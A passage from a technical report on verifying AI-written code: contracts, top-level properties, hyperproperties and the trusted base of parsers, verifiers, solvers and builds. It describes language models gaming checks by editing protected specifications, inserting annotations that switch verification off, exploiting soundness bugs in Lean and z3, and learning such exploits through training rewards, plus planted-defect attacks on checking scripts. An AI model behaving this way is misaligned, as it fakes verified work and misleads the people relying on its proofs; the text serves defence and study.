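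A fuzzer can find some needless restrictions. *LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025) describes a search for inputs that the precondition forbids but the function handles successfully. This search would catch a precondition that required 64 readable bytes for `read_u32`. Finding the bug in `read_tag` requires checking the callers of `read_u32`. Neither the search nor line coverage would reveal it, because the precondition requires exactly the four readable bytes that `read_u32` needs, and every line of `read_u32` still runs.

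### Pass-seeking authors

A generator selected for passing checks will tend to narrow preconditions, because this makes any component check pass if it fails on only some inputs. It may also change things it was supposed to leave alone. *DafnyPro* (2026) describes a language model that was asked to add loop invariants to a program but instead changed a starting value from `a+1` to `a`.

The remedy is to set the preconditions of `main` and all public functions before refinement begins, and not let the generator edit them. Suppose the set precondition of `read_tag` is that `buf` holds `len` bytes. The generator can still narrow the precondition of `read_u32`, but then the call to `read_u32` in `read_tag` fails verification. No permitted change to the contracts can make it pass, so someone has to correct the code.

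### Hostile authors

Without fixed outer preconditions, a hostile author can put a bug in a public function and make every caller inside the program use it safely. BMC-Agent's second stage then finds no caller that triggers the bug, and the guard can accept a precondition that hides it. An attacker can still trigger the bug by calling the function from outside the program. Sun and colleagues observed the same pattern as an ordinary mistake in AI-written code, so a deliberate instance wouldn't look suspicious. They treat unrestricted input as the realistic threat where VibeOS parses packets and files, and assuming unrestricted input is the right default for any public function.

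A hostile author could also exploit the realism audit, because its language model reads the surrounding source code and could be misled by a comment there. Li and colleagues tested how well a model makes this kind of final decision when nobody is trying to mislead it. GPT-5.5 dismissed four of the 40 confirmed bugs, even when given the static analyser's results. EVIDENT scored perfectly on those bugs, but Li and colleagues place deliberate attempts to evade its checks outside the scope of their work, so the score is weak evidence of how it would perform against a hostile author.

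Such an author could also hide the dangerous call behind a function pointer, so that the tool never counts it among the observed callers. A tool can prevent this by treating as public every function whose address the program stores or passes on. This will cause more false alarms, because the verifier must consider arguments that the program never uses.

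## The top-level property and what it leaves out

Fixing the preconditions of public functions settles what a proof may assume, but the proof also depends on the top-level property P, which no step of the refinement loop checks. If P is wrong, a program can pass every check and still not do what the user wants. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) makes the same point about evaluating language models: a tool can judge their code and proofs mechanically only once the specification captures what the user intended.

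The weakest possible P is "true". L(P) then contains every trace, so premise 1 of the two-premise rule, L(A) ∩ L(M1) ⊆ L(P), holds for any component and any assumption. Setting the assumption A to "true" also satisfies premise 2. A model that is allowed to write P can therefore get any program through the loop without exploiting a flaw in the verifier.

Letting the model edit P is just as dangerous, and models do change specifications that they should leave alone. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), models had to annotate existing functions so that the verifier VeriFast could prove them correct. They altered the behaviour of the supplied pre- and postconditions in about 8% of cases. A tool can prevent this by keeping P in a file that the model can't write to and using that copy in the final check.

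### A sorted list

Suppose a program has to sort a list of whole numbers, and P requires the output to be in ascending order. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies P, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The table adds one clause to P at a time and gives a wrong output that P still allows for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Clause added to P | Wrong output still allowed |
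|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | [ ] |
| It is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every element of the output occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every element of the input occurs in the output | [1, 1, 3] |
| Each value occurs equally often in both | none |

Only the last clause leaves [1, 3, 3] as the single possible output, and it makes the three before it unnecessary. A model that tries repeatedly is likely to find the gaps in the weaker versions, because the wrong programs they allow are easier to verify. Returning an empty list needs no loop invariant, while a real sorting function usually needs several.

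The last clause has to count elements, so P will probably call a helper such as `count(list, v)`. If the model wrote that helper and it always returns 0, the counts always agree and the clause has no effect. Vempaty and colleagues give a similar example, in which a function should return the largest element of a list. Its postcondition uses a predicate called `MaxCorrect` that accepts any nonnegative number, so the function can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and still satisfy it.

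Vempaty and colleagues built a quick check that rejects a Dafny program unless some postcondition mentions a predicate or function from a separate specification. It catches missing postconditions, but it can't detect a predicate that is too weak. Every program that their system accepts passes this check, yet 11% of the verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably explain many of these failures, though some could come from errors in translation or in the tests.

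### What a person has to read

Someone has to read the top-level property P, every definition that P uses and the assumptions about the program's inputs. They don't have to read the internal contracts, because sound checks reject any program that violates P, whatever those contracts contain.

*VibeContract* (Wang, 2026) proposes a workflow in which developers review every contract. A model splits a request into tasks and writes contracts for each, and the developer confirms them before the model writes the code. In the paper's example, a single constructor for a bank account gets eight contracts. Wang checked them all by hand and found them correct. But one precondition tests `this.balance`, the new account's field, instead of `balance`, the number passed in. Java sets the field to 0 before the constructor's body runs, so the precondition is always true as written.

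A component check would have caught this slip. Given a balance of −5, the constructor the model wrote before it had any contracts would store −5, violating the postcondition that the stored balance is at least 0. So for internal contracts, a verifier can replace manual checking, which is tiring and unreliable. Wang calls the workflow's reliance on manual checking a key limitation.

Deriving contracts from one top-level assertion, as ConVer does, reduces how much the reviewer has to read. In a program of 200 functions with eight contract clauses each, the reviewer reads the assertion and its definitions instead of 1,600 clauses. Inferring contracts from the code doesn't by itself save this reading, because an inferred contract describes what a function does, and someone still has to decide whether the function should do it.

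One assertion usually covers only one requirement, so most programs need several. Some requirements, such as having no memory errors, are the same for every program. Verifiers for C can generate the memory checks automatically, so a reviewer only has to make sure they are switched on. But the requirements for what a particular program should compute have to come from a source other than the verifier.

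### A property written by a person

The most direct source of the top-level property is a person who knows what the program is for, but people also get specifications wrong. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) describes a well-known example from the B method, a way of developing programs together with their proofs. The specification requires each person added to a database to have a father and a mother already in it. The database starts empty, so nobody can ever add the first person.

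Published benchmarks contain similar mistakes. *ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check whether the input requirements attached to 542 programming tasks matched the task descriptions, and the model classified about 12% of them as misaligned. That figure depends on the model's accuracy, but *Clover* (Sun and colleagues) also reports six incorrect programs in an existing set of human-written Dafny programs.

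Concrete examples catch many errors in a property. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a way to check such examples with a verifier. A test calls the function on an input and asserts the expected result. The verifier uses only the function's contract at the call, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract is strong enough. For example, a test could call the sorting function on [3, 1, 3] and assert that the result is [1, 3, 3]. This test would fail under each of the first four versions of P, since each allows some other result.

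In one of the paper's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak. The function passed verification, but failing tests exposed the mistake. The method also uses assertions that should fail. If the verifier proves one, the postcondition may be too strong or the precondition too weak.

Such tests cover only the inputs someone thought of. If P required correct sorting only for lists of fewer than 100 elements, every test on a short list would pass. A person reading P would see the restriction at once, so tests work best when someone also reads P.

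### A property drafted by a model

A model can also draft the property from a description in ordinary language. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) tested this on 164 Python tasks. The models received each function's name, parameters and description, but not its code, and wrote a precondition and a postcondition. The verifier CrossHair then spent up to 60 seconds looking for a valid input on which a correct reference program violated the postcondition, or an invalid input that the precondition allowed.

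On the first try, 81.1% of GPT-5's contracts survived this search, compared with 72.8% for GPT-4o and 66.7% for the open model CodeQwen 2.5. Richter and Wehrheim call these contracts "sound", meaning that any violation reveals a real bug. This rules out false alarms, whereas soundness as defined earlier rules out false passes. A contract with an accurate precondition and the postcondition "true" would count as sound in their sense, even though every program satisfies it. Their figures are also slightly high, because a search that finds nothing in 60 seconds doesn't prove that a contract is sound.

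Their second measure is more informative about false passes. For each task they had a set of faulty programs, with a median of 55, and they counted a contract as "complete" if it let CrossHair expose all of them. Only 12.9% to 29.9% of the contracts that survived the first search were complete, partly because CrossHair sometimes missed the inputs that would reveal the bugs. When Richter and Wehrheim supplied inputs known to trigger the bugs, the range rose to 18.4% to 39.5%, but most of the contracts still let at least one faulty program pass.

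Richter and Wehrheim also discuss a postcondition that a model wrote, using an older prompt, for a function that should return the largest prime factor of n. The postcondition requires the result to divide n and to have no divisor from 2 up to its own square root. They point out that it doesn't require the largest such factor. It doesn't require a prime either, because a function that always returns 1 satisfies it.

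*Clover* was an earlier attempt to filter out such drafts. It compares three descriptions of the same function: the code, the formal contract and a description in English. It runs six checks, one in each direction between each pair. In one, a verifier checks that the code meets the contract. In each of the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one description from another, and the tool compares the result with the original. If the code returns an empty list but the English description asks for a sorted copy of the list, GPT-4 will probably write an ordinary sorting function from the description. The two functions' outputs will differ, so Clover will reject the code.

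On a set of textbook-level programs, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately wrong ones. But it compares code only on sample inputs, and it relies on GPT-4 to judge whether two English descriptions mean the same thing. It also needs a description precise enough to determine the result for every input, and the code and the contract can both match a description that contains a mistake.

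### Drafting with the code in view

Models often see the code while they write the specification, and faulty code can mislead them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* with 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of which were wrong. Each model received the requirement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for Frama-C to check.

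| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | Wrong programs as a share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% |

Few programs passed, whether wrong or correct, so a pass was weak evidence that the program met its requirement. The results in the last column would be better for a collection with fewer wrong programs. Wang and colleagues' automated classification attributed 111 of the 185 false passes to specifications that followed the faulty code, and the other 74 to specifications that were too weak. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that matched the requirement and exposed the bug.

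Repairing the specification after each failed check helped, but not reliably. Across the three models, the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after the first round of repair and then got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that further repair can make a specification match the faulty code more closely. A wrong program should fail the check, but a loop that revises the specification until the check passes will eventually let the program through.

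These results favour drafting P from the requirement alone, then testing and freezing it before the model sees any code. Wang and colleagues tried something similar by having the model first reason about the pre- and postconditions without the code. This step barely helped on its own, but they didn't freeze the draft, and the model still wrote the final specification with the code in view. Loop invariants can safely wait until the code exists, because the verifier checks them.

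### The previous version as the property

When a model edits an existing program, the old version can serve as the specification. If an older sorting function works, P can require the new one to return the same result for every list. Nobody has to think of the clause about equal counts, and a function that always returns an empty list fails on any non-empty input.

Requiring complete agreement would reject bug fixes, though. Charalambous and colleagues distinguish three forms of equivalence:

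- **Full equivalence** requires both versions to return on the same inputs and to give the same results, including wrong ones.
- **Partial equivalence** requires agreement only on inputs for which the old version returns.
- **Conditional equivalence** requires agreement only where the old version also behaved acceptably, for example by causing no memory error.

Their tool checks conditional equivalence, which allows the new version to differ from the old one only where the old one misbehaved. Such checks are useful because fixes are risky. Charalambous and colleagues cite earlier research that found 14.8% to 24.4% of post-release fixes in major operating systems were incorrect.

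In the test on 272 pairs of functions described earlier, the tool produced no false proofs of equivalence when it ran without contracts. It reported a difference for 14 pairs that the benchmark, EqBench-C, labels equivalent, but some of those labels were wrong. Charalambous and colleagues found nine mislabelled pairs in all, which is good evidence that the check is rigorous.

But 202 of the pairs timed out or caused an error in the tool. Comparing code with its old version also has the gaps described earlier, such as missing old bugs and edits that make a function run forever, and it can't help with a new feature, which has no old version.

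### What inputs and outputs don't show

Even the complete sorting property constrains only how the result relates to the input. A function that satisfies it may never return for some lists, or it may wait an hour, fill the computer's memory or send the list to a stranger before returning the correct result.

Adding requirements can cover most of this behaviour. Termination needs its own proof, as described earlier. Limits on time and memory are safety properties if the verifier's model of the program includes a clock and a count of allocated memory. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a policy that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. This is an ordinary safety property, since one run that reads a file and then writes to the network is enough to refute it. But someone has to think of the requirement, and the verifier's model has to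 record file reads and network writes.

A property about the states before and after a call also leaves out what happens during the call. Jaeger and Hardin specify an airlock whose two doors must never both be open. In the B method, each operation only has to restore this invariant by the time it ends. A malicious developer can therefore write an operation that opens the first door, opens the second, waits, and locks the second again. The proof succeeds even though both doors are open while the operation runs.

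A specification also doesn't constrain what code does with inputs outside the precondition. Jaeger and Hardin give two examples of how a malicious developer can exploit this while still meeting the specification. A function that returns the first element of a list has no specified result for an empty list, so the developer can make it return a secret in that case. A function for reading files has the precondition that the file exists. When someone asks for a missing file, the malicious version creates a hidden file containing confidential data that only a user chosen by the developer can read.

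Ordinary, non-malicious models leave the same gap. Lim and colleagues ran code from five models on inputs that broke the tasks' stated requirements. With standard prompts, the code passed about 75% to 82% of the tasks on valid inputs but rejected none of the invalid ones. The rejection rate rose to between 49% and 53% when the prompt described the requirements and included a few examples of invalid input.

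### Properties that compare several runs

Secrecy is harder to state, because a single run often can't show whether a program has leaked anything. If a program prints 1 and the secret bit is also 1, this could be a leak or a coincidence. To find out, we have to know what the program would have printed if the secret had been 0.

Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a system's whole set of traces a hyperproperty. An ordinary property P is a set of allowed traces, and a system with trace set T satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so we can judge each trace separately. A hyperproperty H is a set of allowed trace sets, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H, so whether a trace is acceptable can depend on the system's other traces. Noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what the public sees, is a hyperproperty. So is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, since one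 slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

This matters for contracts because replacing a specification with code that meets it, which is called refinement, removes possible behaviour. The code's traces are a subset of the specification's, so if every trace of the specification satisfies P, every trace of the code does too. A hyperproperty, however, can hold for the specification and fail for the code. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so seeing one of them reveals nothing. A program that always outputs h refines this system but reveals the secret. A limit on mean response time can fail in the same way if the specification allows both fast and slow responses and the code gives only slow ones.

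The substitution argument for function calls has the same limit. It shows that every real run has a matching run with the stub, which is enough for properties of single runs. But suppose a function's contract guarantees only that the result is 0 or 1. The stub returns either value without reading the secret, while the real function may return the secret bit. A reviewer who examined only the stub could conclude that the possible results don't depend on the secret.

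Jaeger and Hardin turn this freedom into an attack on a login system. One operation returns the list of accounts, and its specification doesn't fix their order. The malicious version returns them in ascending order if the administrator's password is below a number the attacker controls, and in descending order otherwise. Each call can halve the range of possible passwords, so 40 calls are enough to find one among a trillion. Requiring ascending order closes this channel, but the operation can still vary how long it waits depending on the password.

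Multithreaded code can leak in subtler ways. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a program that keeps a secret when each operation on its shared stack happens in one indivisible step. Replacing the stack with a correct implementation whose operations take several steps preserves every safety property of the program, but a scheduler, which decides when each thread runs, can then make a public variable reveal the secret. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) shows that methods for preserving secrecy in sequential programs can miss such leaks because they ignore the intermediate steps.

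### Checking for leaks with two copies

An ordinary verifier can still check for many leaks by examining two copies of the program together. Both copies get the same public input but may get different secrets, and their public outputs must agree:

```c
unsigned a = answer(request, secret1);
unsigned b = answer(request, secret2);
assert(a == b);
```

If `answer` keeps data between calls, each copy needs its own memory. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if k runs are always enough to reveal a violation, the hyperproperty is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. The leak check needs two copies, and a rule that a system must never output all five shares of a divided secret, even over several runs, needs five.

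Refinement also preserves this stricter form of secrecy. It requires every pair of runs with the same public input to look the same to the public, and removing runs can't create a new pair that differs. So contracts are safe to use here, although they may cause false alarms. If the contract of `answer` guarantees only a result of 0 or 1, the stub can return 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, and the assertion fails. If the contract states that the result is `request % 2`, the assertion passes, and the component check rejects any code that returns the secret instead.

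The check covers only what the assertion compares. To detect a leak through timing, the verifier would need to model how long each copy takes and compare those times too. This method can't verify a limit on the mean response time, because no finite set of slow runs refutes such a limit, since enough fast runs could always bring the mean back down.

### Forbidding effects by default

If the checks are sound, hostile components can't violate the proved property, even if one author designed them all to cooperate. But they can do anything the property doesn't rule out. A reviewer can't list every harmful action in advance, and an author who reads the property can look for one the reviewer missed.

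A better approach is to list what each component may do and forbid everything else. Frame conditions already work this way for writes to memory, and the same rule can cover files, network connections and calls to the operating system. A sorting function, for example, may only read its input and write its result. If it opens a network connection, the check fails, even if nobody foresaw that it might. An omission from the list now causes a false alarm instead of a false pass.

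Jaeger and Hardin recommend a similar default for inputs. In the B method, a precondition allows any result when a caller violates it, while a guard makes the operation test the condition and do nothing if it is false. With a guard, the function for reading files could no longer create a hidden file when the requested one is missing. The test takes a little time at each call, but it remains in the finished program and so also protects against unverified callers.

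The list of permitted effects is part of the top-level property, so a person has to read it and the model mustn't add to it. The operating system can enforce parts of the list while the program runs, including limits on time and memory. The time limit also stops any function that would otherwise never return.

Permitted effects can still leak secrets, as the order of the account list does in Jaeger and Hardin's attack. Frame conditions don't prevent this because they restrict what a function may write, not what it may read. A component that handles secrets and communicates with the outside needs the two-copy check. Where possible, splitting the program so that the communicating component has no access to the secret is simpler. For example, a sorting function without access to the password can't reveal it through the order of its output or its running time.

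## What must still be trusted: translators, verifiers and the build

Preventing the model from changing the top-level property doesn't help if the tools that check it are wrong. The trusted base excludes the contract generator but still has eight parts, and an error in any of them can let an unsafe program pass.

| Trusted part | Example of an error | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Reads 010 as 8 in a format where it means 10 | A proof about a different program or formula |
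| Contract translation | Compares signed numbers in one language and unsigned ones in another | A function that breaks the contract its callers rely on |
| Models of libraries and hardware | Leaves out a result that a system call can return | Every bug that needs that result |
| Verifier | Generates no check for one kind of memory access | Any bad access of that kind |
| Solver | Reports no solution when one exists | The bug that the solution would have exposed |
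| Script that combines verdicts | Counts an unchecked function as passed | Any bug in that function, and in callers that rely on its contract |
| Compiler | Removes a bounds check | An unsafe program built from safe source code |
| Build and deployment | Ships an older version of a file | Code that nobody verified |

ConVer's removal of frame conditions on pointers belongs in the second row. A proof also assumes that the logic it uses is consistent, but this is the least worrying assumption. As *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out, every proof in a given logic shares it, and mathematicians have studied it for a century.

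### Parsers and translators

A solver can answer correctly and still cause a false pass if it was given the wrong problem. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build formally verified checkers for solver answers and compared existing tools with them. One of those tools, drat-trim, checks proofs that a logical formula has no solution. One test formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, so it has a solution. The file writes the second condition as −010, which drat-trim reads as an octal number, −8. The formula then appears to require variable 8 to be both true and false, and drat-trim accepts a proof that it has no solution.

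Another example involves Sundance, a new solver for program verification. Solvers let a tool add a condition temporarily and withdraw it later. Philipp's test file requires x = 1, withdraws that condition and then requires x = 2, so x = 2 is a solution. Sundance ignores the withdrawal, reports that there is no solution and supplies a proof. The proof is valid, but it shows only that x can't be both 1 and 2. In verification, "no solution" means that no counterexample exists, so this error could lead a verifier to accept incorrect code.

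Contract translation can also fail silently, so PolyVer states correct translation as an assumption. Chen and colleagues note that the model checker UCLID5 has separate comparisons for signed and unsigned numbers. Suppose a contract guarantees a result below 8, and the component check uses the signed comparison while the system check uses the unsigned one. A function that returns 4,294,967,295 passes its component check, because its 32 bits represent −1 as a signed number. The system check assumes the result is from 0 to 7, so it accepts a caller that uses the result as an index into an eight-byte buffer.

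Many verifiers first translate the program into a simpler language designed for verification. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026) traces known soundness bugs in three verifiers, Prusti, VerCors and Nagini, to this step. VerCors mapped the types `int` and `short` to the same type, and Nagini's translation lost updates to static fields, so it could use an outdated value. Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the part of Verus that reads Rust code. Each lets ordinary-looking code prove a false statement, even though the solver correctly solves the problem it receives.

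### Models of libraries and hardware

A proof about a formal model covers the deployed system only if the model includes everything the system can do. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, this condition is a claim about the physical world, so no mathematical proof can settle it.

Formal models are sometimes wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, on the RISC-V processor architecture. The verification found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the processor.

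Bugs in library code can undermine even a proof assistant. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. The bug was in a low-level function for cutting up strings, not in Lean's kernel. Such a bug can affect proofs because Lean lets an author settle a proof step by running compiled code. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that this option adds the whole compiler to the trusted base, and that known bugs there have produced proofs of false statements.

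### Verifiers and solvers

Sun and colleagues tested 29 Linux drivers, all with a reachable error. Running on its own, ESBMC reached a definite verdict on 11 of them. It was wrong on one, megaraid_mm, which it declared safe using k-induction, a method that tries to extend a bounded check to any number of loop iterations. When BMC-Agent used ESBMC for bounded checks, it gave no wrong "safe" verdicts. One error is too few to estimate a rate, but it occurred on ordinary driver code that nobody had written to fool a verifier.

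Philipp's tests also found wrong answers in five solvers, including z3, which Verus relies on. One formula requires a set that contains 0, lies within {0, 1, 2, 3} and has four elements when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution, but z3 reported that there was none, even with its default settings. Verus never uses this feature of z3, so the error doesn't affect its verdicts. Philipp reported three defects in z3 on 18 November 2026. By 21 November, its maintainers had closed all three reports, two with a fix.

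Proof assistants are supposed to be safer because a small kernel checks every step. But between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers fixed five ways to make it accept a proof of a false statement:

- Lean (2026) 4.32.1 fixed the first, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Lean 4.32.2 fixed the second. Ramana Kumar had used it, with AI assistance, in a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers.
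- Lean 4.33.1 fixed the other three, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. In one of them, the kernel's answer to whether two expressions were equal could depend on the comparisons it had made before.

According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0, the three bugs that OpenAI reported are all triggered only by deliberately constructed input. They matter almost exclusively to people who check proofs from an untrusted source rather than their own.

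Random testing supports this distinction. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) reports no false passes when the verifier Boogie was run on three million generated programs. But it notes that exposing soundness bugs in a solver such as z3 takes specially built formulas, which random generation is unlikely to produce. An author looking for a false pass can build such formulas on purpose.

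Other tests have found soundness bugs in widely used tools. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) found two in CPAchecker, which had won that year's software verification competition. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports several in commercial tools that chip designers use to approve hardware, although its author is "not fully sold" on how dangerous bugs in verification tools are. That doubt is reasonable when the code's author only makes mistakes, but the Lean bugs make it much harder to defend when the code's author searches for flaws in the verifier.

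### Scripts, compilers and builds

Correct verdicts can still turn into a wrong report. As a test, Philipp's project swapped the exit commands that one of its checkers runs after a pass and after a failure. Verus accepted the altered checker, which then printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. In another case, an AI agent wrote a test to compare files, but it compared none because the file names were wrong. A script that combines verdicts should therefore start from a list of every function and require a recorded pass for each one, so that a missing result counts as a failure.

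Compilers also have soundness bugs. Safe Rust relies on the compiler to reject programs that could misuse memory. According to *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (2026), 22 of 301 bugs in an earlier collection let the compiler accept programs it should have rejected, and existing compiler-testing tools had found none of them.

The runtime library that a compiled program needs to run is another risk. Regehr (2026) points to a case where fuzzing found real problems in formally verified code. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime library. The proofs had assumed that the library was correct.

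The build settings also have to match those used for verification. On many 64-bit systems, the C type `unsigned long` has 64 bits, while on 32-bit systems it usually has 32. Suppose a program uses this type to multiply 65,536 by 65,536 and reserves that many bytes. The result fits into 64 bits but wraps round to 0 in 32. A proof made with the 64-bit setting would not apply to the 32-bit program, which would reserve 0 bytes and then write data as if it had reserved the full amount.

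A reproducible build produces identical files from the same source code and tools. If an independent party rebuilds the program from the verified source and gets a file identical to the released program, the release came from that source. But if both parties use the same faulty compiler, both files contain the same error.

### Why repeated attempts matter

With a correct checker, retries can't create a false pass, so a model may try as often as the budget allows.

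A small hole in the checker changes this. Suppose it wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 10,000, and a model submits 5,000 bad candidates. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a verifier's errors follow patterns. An average error rate of one in 10,000 can therefore be far from a particular model's success rate. z3 gave its wrong answer to a particular kind of question about sets. A model that has found this pattern can reuse it across programs and succeed nearly every time, while one that never produces such questions won't benefit from the error however often it tries.

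Training can teach a model to exploit flaws in the checker. Developers often reward a model whenever a checker accepts its proof, and training then makes the rewarded behaviour more common. On a task that the model can't yet solve honestly, every accepted attempt is a false pass, so training rewards only the exploit. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends the strictest available checking for rewards used in training.

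People disagree about how long such an exploit could stay hidden. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a 2026 forum post, Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. The proof must also pass Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs. Both expect models to cheat. Thomas is betting that the Lean community would notice, because Lean offers many ways to inspect a proof and exploits tend to look odd under at least one of them.

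Developers can limit the damage from soundness bugs by keeping every accepted proof and checking it again whenever such a bug is fixed. Rechecking takes little work compared with finding the proofs, and it catches false passes that relied on the bug.

### Annotations that switch checking off

If a model may use the features that tell a verifier to skip a check, it can get unproven code accepted without exploiting a bug in the verifier. An `assume` statement makes Dafny or Verus accept a condition without proof, and an axiom does the same for a general statement in Lean. Verus also has a marker that makes it trust a function's contract without checking the body. These features are documented and have legitimate uses, such as describing an operating-system call whose source code the verifier can't read, but each use adds a statement to the trusted base. Philipp cites earlier projects in which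 models used such features to pass verification.

The remedy is to forbid these annotations in generated text. The build settings and the verifier's options, including loop bounds, belong in files that the model can't change, as does the top-level property. If the program needs an assumption about the operating system, a person should write it in one of those files.

Enforcing the ban is harder than it sounds. Philipp's project deliberately planted defects and recorded which ones its automatic checks accepted:

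| Planted defect | Number tried | Accepted at first | Accepted after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof for a verified checker | 5 | 0 | no fix needed |
| Error in the translation for the solver | 39 | 0 | no fix needed |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden annotation that disables checking | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

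The verified checkers and the tool that checks the translation stopped every attack, while the ordinary scripts around them let most attacks through. The last column is only weak evidence that the fixes work, because it repeats the attacks they were written to stop. The scripts also ran under the same user account as the AI agents, so an agent could have disabled them. Running the final check on a separate machine, to which the model can only submit text, would prevent this.

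Searching the text for forbidden words is a weak check, since an annotation can enter the program indirectly. The proof assistant Lean allows a better check because it can list every axiom that a finished theorem depends on. Comparator rejects a proof that uses any axiom outside a short approved list.

### Certificates and small checkers

When a solver finds a solution, anyone can substitute the values and confirm it. When it reports that no solution exists, there is nothing to inspect unless it also supplies a certificate, a proof that a much simpler program can check. Philipp illustrates one common format with four conditions on x and y, written here in words:

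```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y

5.  x                 because of 1 and 2
6.  contradiction     because of 5, 3 and 4
```

Lines 5 and 6 are the certificate. To check line 5, the checker assumes x is false. Condition 1 then forces y to be true, which violates condition 2, so x must be true. For line 6, x is true, so condition 3 forces y to be true, which violates condition 4. The certificate lists the conditions to use at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search. The solver can be arbitrarily large and complicated, because a mistake in it can only produce a certificate that fails the check.

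The checker still has to be correct. A widely used one, lrat-check, accepts a final line that declares a contradiction without giving reasons. Philipp's agents therefore proved their checkers correct. The specification of the checker for this format takes 26 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. On one processor thread, the verified checker is as fast as the fastest unverified one.

The agents also extended z3 to write certificates and used them to check the solver answers in Verus. All 3,726 answers from 20 Rust packages passed. The check took about as long as the original verification, so certificates roughly double the running time. The 20 packages were the project's own, and other code may use features that the certificates don't yet cover.

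A certificate shows only that the solver's answer is correct for the query it was given. Philipp's project uses translation validation to check that query, recomputing the last step of Verus's translation each time and comparing the results. The earlier steps, starting from the Rust code, must still be trusted. The validator reported full success in every round of testing, but its underlying definitions failed four of the six independent reviews. In one of those four, the reviewer built a file that two trusted parsers read differently, and a false proof passed.

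People who read specifications take on much of the work. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of proofs and verified code, which nobody had to review. A person still had to review about 5,100 lines of definitions. The project also trusts 7,300 lines of parsers and related code that were tested but not reviewed.

### Proofs that travel with the code

In the 1990s, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which a supplier sends a program together with a proof that it meets the recipient's safety policy. The recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient has to trust the policy and the proof checker, but not the supplier, the language model or the tool that found the proof.

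*Keel* (2026) applies the idea to eBPF, a part of the Linux kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. The kernel checks these programs with a built-in verifier, and attached proofs let it accept some safe programs it would otherwise reject. *Keel* replaces an earlier, unverified proof checker, in which its developers found bugs. They proved that the new checker never accepts an invalid proof, never misuses memory, and has running time and memory use that grow at most in proportion to the size of its input. Without a limit on running time, a hostile supplier could stall the kernel with a proof that takes too long to check.

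### Witnesses and second verifiers

A verifier can also export the main ideas of its proof, such as the loop invariants, as a witness. A separate tool, the validator, then uses the witness to redo the proof from the program's source code. Because it starts from the source, it can catch errors in the first verifier's translation, which a certificate for the solver's result can't. But a validator is usually a full verifier with its own parser and solver, so it provides a second check but doesn't make the trusted base small.

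The annual software verification competition, SV-COMP, uses witnesses in its scoring. Beyer reports in *Software Verification and Witness Validation* that a correct "safe" verdict in 2024 earned two points, and only if a validator confirmed it, while a wrong one lost the tool 32 points. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 competition evaluated 61 verifiers and 16 validators on 36,402 tasks in C.

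The simplest cross-check is to run two unrelated verifiers and accept a program only if both pass it. If each wrongly accepted one bad candidate in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would accept only one bad candidate in 100 million. Over 5,000 bad candidates, the chance of at least one false pass would fall from 39% with one verifier to 0.005% with both.

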